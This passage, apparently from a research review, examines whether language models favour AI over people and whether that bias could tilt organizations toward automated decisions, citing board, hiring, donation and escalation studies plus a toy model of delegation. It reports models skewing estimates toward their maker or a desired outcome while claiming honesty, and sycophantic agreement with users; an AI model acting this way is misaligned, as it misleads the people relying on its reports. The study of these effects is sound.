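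Together, the two studies suggest that models prefer people working with AI both to AI replacing people and to people working without AI. But the studies tested different models on different questions, and neither offered all three options at once. Guey and colleagues also had no benchmark for whether AI assistance improves hiring, and they rightly call the result a preference rather than a bias.

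### Proposals to hand over decisions

An experiment in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to delegation. In it, simulated company boards made up of copies of GPT-4o voted on written proposals. Some proposals would transfer executive decisions to autonomous AI agents, while others were ordinary operational changes. About half of each kind contained a serious flaw, such as a breach of regulations or an arithmetic error.

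The researchers gave all members of a board the same attitude to AI. The table shows how much more often each board approved proposals to delegate decisions to AI than ordinary proposals.

| Board's assigned attitude | All proposals (points) | Flawed proposals only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI | +15.8 | +27.8 |
| Uses AI pragmatically | +17.1 | +36.4 |
| No mention of AI | +0.6 | +8.1 |
| Wants human oversight of AI | −5.4 | −3.5 |

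The board whose instructions didn't mention AI is probably the closest to an ordinary chatbot, and overall it barely favored delegation. More worryingly, the pragmatic board approved flawed plans to delegate far more readily than other flawed plans, even though its instructions stressed accountability and expressed no particular trust in AI. The flaws were detectable, since the board that wanted oversight rejected most flawed proposals of both kinds.

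These results come from one old model and only 77 different texts. The pool of 154 proposals counts each text twice, once labeled as written by AI and once as written by a person. The AI label didn't raise approval on any board. Mao and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o without an assigned attitude, so we don't know which way it leans by default.

The same study found that a wider range of models disfavored résumés that emphasized human oversight of AI. The researchers rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés to express different attitudes to AI and asked seven models to choose between versions of the same résumé. Every model tended to reject the version that stressed checking AI's work and keeping decisions with people, even when the alternative didn't mention AI. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the alternative's share of wins was 62 percentage points higher than its share of losses.

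Gemini 3 Flash preferred a pragmatic attitude to a trusting one, so the models weren't simply rewarding praise of AI. They often explained their choices by calling the candidates who weren't skeptical more "efficient" or "strategic". If they judge business plans by the same standard, they could rate a plan lower for keeping people in charge. But the study tested this only with résumés, where a sentence about caution takes up space that could describe an achievement.

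### Deciding or asking a person

A model working as an agent must choose whether to act on its own judgment or pass the case to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on predictions about hotel bookings, loan approvals, toxic comments and films. The models also received an estimate of how accurate a prediction was likely to be.

The best choice depends on the cost of a mistake. If *p* is the chance that the model is right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of an error, while asking a person always costs that person's time. The model should therefore act only if:

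*p* > 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

If a wrong loan decision costs four times as much as a loan officer's time, the model should act when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Without any information about costs, the models behaved very differently from one another and showed no common tendency to keep decisions for the machine. GPT-5 mini was as likely to act as to ask when its prediction was about 53% accurate. For GPT-5 nano, from the same company, the figure was 91%. On the fitted trend, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B would have acted less than half the time even with perfect accuracy.

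The models' overestimates of their own accuracy were a more consistent problem, occurring in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Such overestimates would lead a model to act when it should ask. Telling GPT-5 mini that errors were four times as bad as asking, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%.

The study treats the recorded human decision as correct, so asking a person always gives the right answer. It can't show what a model would do if the person were less accurate than the model, which is when delegating to the model is most tempting.

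Private users can also ask a chatbot to decide for them. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models with 500 requests in which a user asked the model to make an important choice, such as whether to quit a job, and promised to act on the answer. A model scored well if it left the decision to the user, and the average score was 39.2%. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%.

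The ranking of models hardly changed when Claude, Gemini or GPT-4.1 graded the answers instead of OpenAI's o3. This suggests that self-preference doesn't explain why o3 scored highest among OpenAI's models.

The low scores partly reflect pressure from the user. In early trials, the models consistently declined to decide, so the researchers added reasons for them to do so, such as the user's stress. Even then, the models typically expressed hesitation before recommending a course of action, which some users would reasonably want. The test shows that many models will choose for a user who insists, but not whether they would advise the user to let an AI choose.

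### The missing comparison

No study has yet asked current models to choose whether a person, a person with AI, or AI alone should make a realistic decision, and also given them evidence of how well each performs.

| Study | Person alone | Person with AI | AI or algorithm alone | Known best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues, bets | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Romasanta and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
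| Guey and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mao and colleagues, boards | No | No | Yes | Only for flawed proposals |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The betting experiment has the best benchmark, but it presents the algorithm only as a column of predictions, with no price, developer or stated method. No study in the table tests whether a model would favor another language model over an expert with a slightly better record. None of them follows a longer conversation in which a manager describes a real department, objects to the first suggestion and asks again.

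## Whether these tendencies would lead to more automated decisions

The worry that biased models could speed up automation depends on four claims. The preferences that researchers measure would have to show up in the advice people get. That advice would have to favor handing decisions to AI, not just using it. People would have to follow it, and different models would have to err in the same direction, since opposite errors would largely cancel out. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and it is weakest for the claim that models that favor AI also favor delegating decisions to it.

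### Two versions of the concern

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures have always depended on people. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to educate its citizens, and soldiers and officials can refuse an order. These safeguards weaken as AI takes over the work. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose business to competitors that give AI more control, and states would face similar pressure from rival states.

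In this argument, AI spreads because it is cheaper or better and each organization that adopts it gains something, not because AI systems give biased advice. Advice comes in later, when politicians still formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. If those systems overrated AI, their advice would add to the existing pressure to adopt it.

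Jan Kulveit also co-wrote the blind-choice study by Laurito and colleagues, which describes two ways that a preference for model-written text could harm people. In the more cautious scenario, companies use models to screen many offers and applications. People who write without a good chatbot lose out, so access to one becomes a "gate tax" on doing business. In the more speculative scenario, AI agents trade for themselves and increasingly deal with each other, which gradually pushes people out of the market.

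In both scenarios, models already make or shape the choices. Their preference affects who is chosen, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to hand a decision over to a model. Finding out whether models advise people to automate decisions therefore requires separate evidence.

### From measured preferences to advice

The most direct test of whether preferences carry over into advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models, which they don't name, compare all 2,556 pairs of 72 possible donation recipients, then ranked the recipients by each model's choices. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the model which of two recipients to donate to. Nothing in these conversations told the model to act on its preferences.

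The models' advice followed their preferences almost exactly, and the two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they ranked low.

The preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. For one of the two that did better, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one. A model that prefers AI might therefore recommend it more often without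 doing worse work for people who decline it.

The near-perfect correlations are less surprising given how similar the questions "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are. A model could answer both by judging which recipient does more good, and its advice would then match its preference without being distorted by it. The researchers also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and told them that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences.

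*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reveals distortion by changing a detail that should not affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes. In one test, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

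Another of their tests shows how a preference can affect an estimate. A user asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was 40 million or less. In one conversation, the summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows that the model first estimated 54 million, then revised the figure to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while repeatedly asserting that it was being honest. Managers also ask chatbots for estimates, such as how many hours a new system would save. A few generous assumptions in those estimates could make automation look worthwhile even before the chatbot recommends anything.

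Betley and colleagues point out that many of the biases are small, and that they wrote the tests themselves and tried them first on Claude models. The investment test is also limited because it compares AI companies with each other. A model that was equally overoptimistic about all of them would show no bias, so the test can't measure whether models favor AI in general.

A preference that a model shows when it makes a decision itself can also disappear when it advises people. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied people deciding how much of a possible £97 prize they would give to a malaria charity. When ChatGPT-5.5 made the decision itself, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts. When it discussed the decision with people, it suggested an average of £36.70 in the conversations where it named a sum. Human advisors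 suggested £35.90.

Maier and colleagues think the model adapted to each person's point of view. That would explain why their result differs from the donation rankings, because the simulated user in the donation study expressed no view. A manager who types a single question about automating loan approvals may get an answer close to the model's own leaning, while one who first explains the department's problems and what the staff want may get their own opinion back.

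In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people discussed decisions from 30 areas with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. A chatbot like this would encourage automation among managers who already wanted it and discourage it among those who didn't, so the overall effect would depend more on the managers' opinions than on whether the model favors automation.

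### From favoring AI to favoring delegation

The studies of business advice offer little evidence that models lean toward delegating decisions to AI. Models tended to choose augmentation over automation, and a simulated board with no assigned attitude to AI approved plans to delegate about as often as other plans.

Even the models' lean toward AI-assisted hiring was a preference for people working with AI over people working alone. Guey and colleagues still sensibly advise organizations not to rely on a model's own assessment when deciding whether to adopt AI in hiring. Asking a second model wouldn't help much, because all ten models leaned the same way.

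A preference for augmentation could still lead to more automated decisions. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) doubt that augmentation reliably leaves the decision with a person. Their definition of delegation includes both handing over a decision outright and adopting an AI's recommendation with little checking or thought. For example, a loan officer who has two minutes per application may simply accept a refusal that the software has already written. The software would then make most of the decisions, even though the bank had followed advice to augment its staff.

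Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno stress that whether this happens depends on the officer's time, information and incentives. They also acknowledge that most studies measure whether people use AI or intend to, not whether they rely on it when something important is at stake.

### Whether people follow slanted advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely people follow biased AI recommendations in hiring. The experiment had 528 participants and 1,526 trials. In each trial, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four had similar qualifications, according to an earlier check by 40 other people. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded trials in which someone picked that candidate.

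Participants therefore had to choose either both white candidates and one other, or one white candidate and two others. The table shows how often participants and the simulated AI each favored the white candidates for well-paid jobs. The moderate bias came from tests of real language models.

| AI's recommendations | AI favored white candidates | People favored white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
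| No bias | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias toward the others | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias toward the others | 0% | 9% |

People's choices matched the moderately biased AI's recommendations almost exactly, and they resisted the severely biased AI only a little. Even participants who rated the recommendations as low quality were about 45 percentage points less likely to favor the white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

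Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary by the experiment's researchers, adds that studies of medical diagnosis and judging emotions have found similar effects. It argues that rules requiring a person to take part in important decisions don't deal with this problem.

The donation experiment seems to point the other way. Maier and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss their decision with ChatGPT, discuss it with another participant, or decide without advice. Those who talked to ChatGPT rated their advisor much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than those who talked to another participant did. But they gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences in donations was statistically significant.

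The test statistics imply that talking to ChatGPT could have changed the average donation by anything from a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1, compared with no advice, so the result doesn't show that advice from AI has no effect. About a third of the people with a human advisor believed they were talking to a machine, but leaving them out didn't change the donation result.

The results probably differ mainly because the donors didn't receive slanted advice. ChatGPT and the human advisors suggested nearly the same sums, so donors could have followed either one and given about the same amount. ChatGPT also supported what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never openly challenged it. The donation experiment tested whether the source of advice matters, while the hiring experiment tested the effect of biased advice.

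The decisions were also different. The donors were choosing what to do with their own money, and the sum they named before the conversation strongly predicted the sum they gave. The people choosing candidates had no stake in the outcome and no good reason to prefer one qualified stranger to another. They could follow the AI quickly without picking a worse candidate.

Another experiment, which Maier and colleagues cite, fits this explanation. Leib and colleagues found that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, and that it made no difference whether the advice came from a person or an AI.

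Decisions about automation can resemble either experiment. A department head whose own team is at risk has strong views and will probably behave more like the donors, while an official with an afternoon to sort 40 proposals from software companies is closer to the people reading résumés. No participants in these experiments had to decide whether to hand decisions to a machine, so the results can't show how often managers would follow advice to automate.

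### How much difference a bias would make

A simple model with invented numbers shows where a bias would matter. Suppose a company scores how well decisions turn out when its staff make them and when AI does. AI's advantage on each kind of task is its score minus the staff's. Suppose these advantages follow a bell curve with a mean of −5 points and a standard deviation of 10. Staff are then better at the typical kind of task, but AI is better at about 31% of them.

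An unbiased advisor recommends delegating a task whenever AI's advantage is above zero. A biased advisor adds *b* points to AI's score before comparing. If the company always follows the advice, the share of tasks it delegates is:

share delegated = Φ((mean + *b*) / standard deviation)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. Without bias, the company delegates Φ(−0.5), or 31% of tasks. With a bias of 3 points, it delegates Φ(−0.2), or 42%. The table shows the same calculation for weaker and stronger AI.

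| AI's average advantage | Delegated without bias | Delegated with a 3-point bias | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| −5 | 31% | 42% | 11 |
| +5 | 69% | 79% | 10 |
| +20 | 98% | 99% | 1 |

A fixed bias changes the most recommendations when people and AI perform about equally well on many tasks. When AI is far worse or far better, three extra points for AI seldom change the recommendation.

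The mistakes are also hard to notice. In the −5 case, AI is less than 3 points worse than the staff on every task the company wrongly delegates, and about 1.5 points worse on average. Delegating exactly the right tasks would improve the company's average score by about 2 points, and following the biased advisor still achieves 91% of that gain. The company hands over a third more decisions than it should but loses very little performance, so a manager who checked only the overall results might conclude that the advice was excellent.

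Competition may not correct such small errors either. Laurito and colleagues discuss the economist Gary Becker's classic argument that the effects of biased employers disappear over time in a perfectly competitive market, but they note that more recent theories allow bias to last when markets work less smoothly. In the invented example, the biased company falls behind an unbiased rival by only 0.17 points per task, which would be easy to miss among the other differences between two companies.

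Not every manager will follow the advice. If 40% followed it and the rest judged each task correctly, the share of tasks delegated would rise from 31% to about 35%. An advisor that favors augmentation too strongly might instead take 3 points off AI's score, and would then recommend delegating only 21% of tasks.

In this model, a 3-point bias has the same effect on delegation as a 3-point improvement in AI. If AI improved by 5 points a year relative to the staff, the company with the biased advisor would delegate each task about seven months before the other company. Both would eventually delegate nearly everything, so a constant bias would mainly affect the timing.

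That conclusion depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress. If progress stopped while AI's average advantage was still −5, the case for near-total delegation would disappear, but the biased advisor's extra 11 points would remain. Biased advice would then account for a larger share of any excess delegation.

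### Shared errors and feedback

If different advisors make opposite mistakes, the overall share of tasks delegated to AI hardly changes. Suppose half the companies in the example use an advisor that adds 3 points to AI's score and the other half use one that subtracts 3. The two groups delegate 42% and 21% of tasks, so the average is about 32%, almost the same as with no bias. Individual companies still make mistakes, but these mostly cancel out in the average. If every advisor adds 3 points, they don't cancel out, and the average rises to 42%.

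Language models make some of the same errors and some conflicting ones. All 11 models in the salary and degree tests erred in AI's favor, and the models in the strategy study agreed on augmentation. But Betley and colleagues often found large differences between leading models on the same test. Chatbots that prefer their own maker's products also direct customers to different suppliers, which has more effect on which AI people buy than on whether they buy any.

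Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn of a "monoculture of advice". They adapt the idea from Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that society can be worse off when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, even if it makes each of them more accurate. How far this applies to chatbots depends on how few companies supply them, how similar their answers are, and how often people act on those answers. Personalized answers and differently worded questions would weaken the effect. Chatbots' tendency to agree with users would also weaken it, because advice that follows each manager's opinion varies as much as those opinions do.

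Models' advice could also influence the advice of later models, because models learn from what people write, and people's decisions increasingly reflect what models have told them. If models encourage banks to automate, the banks' press releases and case studies may enter the training data of the next models and make automation look like normal practice. Removing model-written text wouldn't solve this, because people would have written the press releases about real decisions.

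The total bias depends heavily on the strength of this loop. Suppose the first advisors have a bias of 3 points, and each new generation adds half as much bias as the previous one did. The total (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …) approaches 6 points, and the company in the example ends up delegating 54% of tasks. If each generation added as much as the one before, the bias would grow without limit.

Nobody has measured this ratio for advice about automation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite evidence that words typical of chatbots have become more common in academic writing and even in podcasts. This shows that models can influence how people express themselves, but not that they change how people run a bank. The feedback could also reduce the bias, because automated systems that fail in public prompt critical articles, and later models will be trained on those too.

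A different kind of feedback works through people's skills. Kulveit and colleagues call it "anticipatory disinvestment" when companies and individuals stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. A bank that expects software to approve its loans may stop training new loan officers. Some years later, the remaining officers are less capable, and software that was once 2 points worse than the staff now outperforms them, although it hasn't improved.

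Laurito and colleagues describe a similar process arising from the preference for model-written text. People who lose business because of a bias have less money to invest and fewer useful contacts, so they may actually become worse trading partners. Others then have a valid reason to avoid them.

In both cases, the early mistake changes the evidence that would later reveal it. A study comparing the software with the bank's remaining officers would find that automation had been the right choice. To judge the original advice fairly, the bank would need a record of how well its officers performed before it stopped training them.

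### Replies to the concern

One reply is that newer models are much better at judging track records. In the rerun of the betting experiment, they nearly always backed the more accurate source, whether it was a person or an algorithm. This should help any organization that can give the model accurate track records for both its staff and the software.

But the rerun didn't include close comparisons, where bias has the most effect. Many managers also have no comparable record for their staff. They ask the chatbot to estimate how well the AI would do, and any bias affects that estimate. Betley and colleagues found biased estimates in models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8, so improvements in the models' abilities haven't removed this problem.

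Another reply is that models repeat whatever is fashionable, and fashions change. The current fashion for augmentation may be slowing automation. If automation later becomes fashionable, that could also reverse, and the errors could even out over time.

They would even out only if companies could reverse their decisions as easily as they made them. A company that uses AI to assist its staff can automate the work later, but one that has already automated it and dismissed the staff must recruit and train people before it can go back. In the extreme case where decisions never return to people, the invented company would move to 42% during a period of enthusiasm and stay there when its advisor became too cautious. Some decisions are easier to reverse, especially if the company kept a few experienced people, so evening out is more likely for a marketing department that tries out automatic pricing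 than for a hospital that closes a training program.

The strongest reply is that recommending AI is right wherever AI does the job better. In the invented example, 31% of tasks should go to AI, and an advisor that always favored people would make worse decisions about those tasks. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that AI advice can help people who can't afford a professional. A fair assessment has to compare biased AI advisors with the consultants, colleagues and salespeople whom managers would otherwise ask, and those people have biases too.

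This reply is correct about performance, but there are other reasons to keep a person in charge. A loan officer can explain a refusal to the applicant, reconsider it and answer to a regulator for it. An official can decline to apply a rule where it would be cruel. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that a chatbot's advice carries no professional responsibility or liability. A person who approves every recommendation without reading it provides few of these benefits, so these are mainly reasons to have a person who reviews recommendations and can reject them.

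The same model can include these reasons. Suppose the company decides that having a person answer for a decision is worth 5 points of performance. It should then delegate only the 16% of tasks where AI's advantage is more than 5 points. An advisor that estimates performance perfectly but ignores accountability would recommend delegating 31%. That is 15 percentage points too many, compared with the 11 caused by the bias toward AI. Tests of accuracy would not detect this error, which can arise because the user asked only which option performs better.

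Even with a fixed value on accountability, the same company would delegate 93% of its tasks if AI's average advantage reached +20, so the concern that Kulveit and colleagues raise would remain. They argue that the loss of human influence depends on what all institutions do together, and that it could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked. One bank that automates its lending contributes little to this loss, so accurate advice about the bank's own interests would not account for it.
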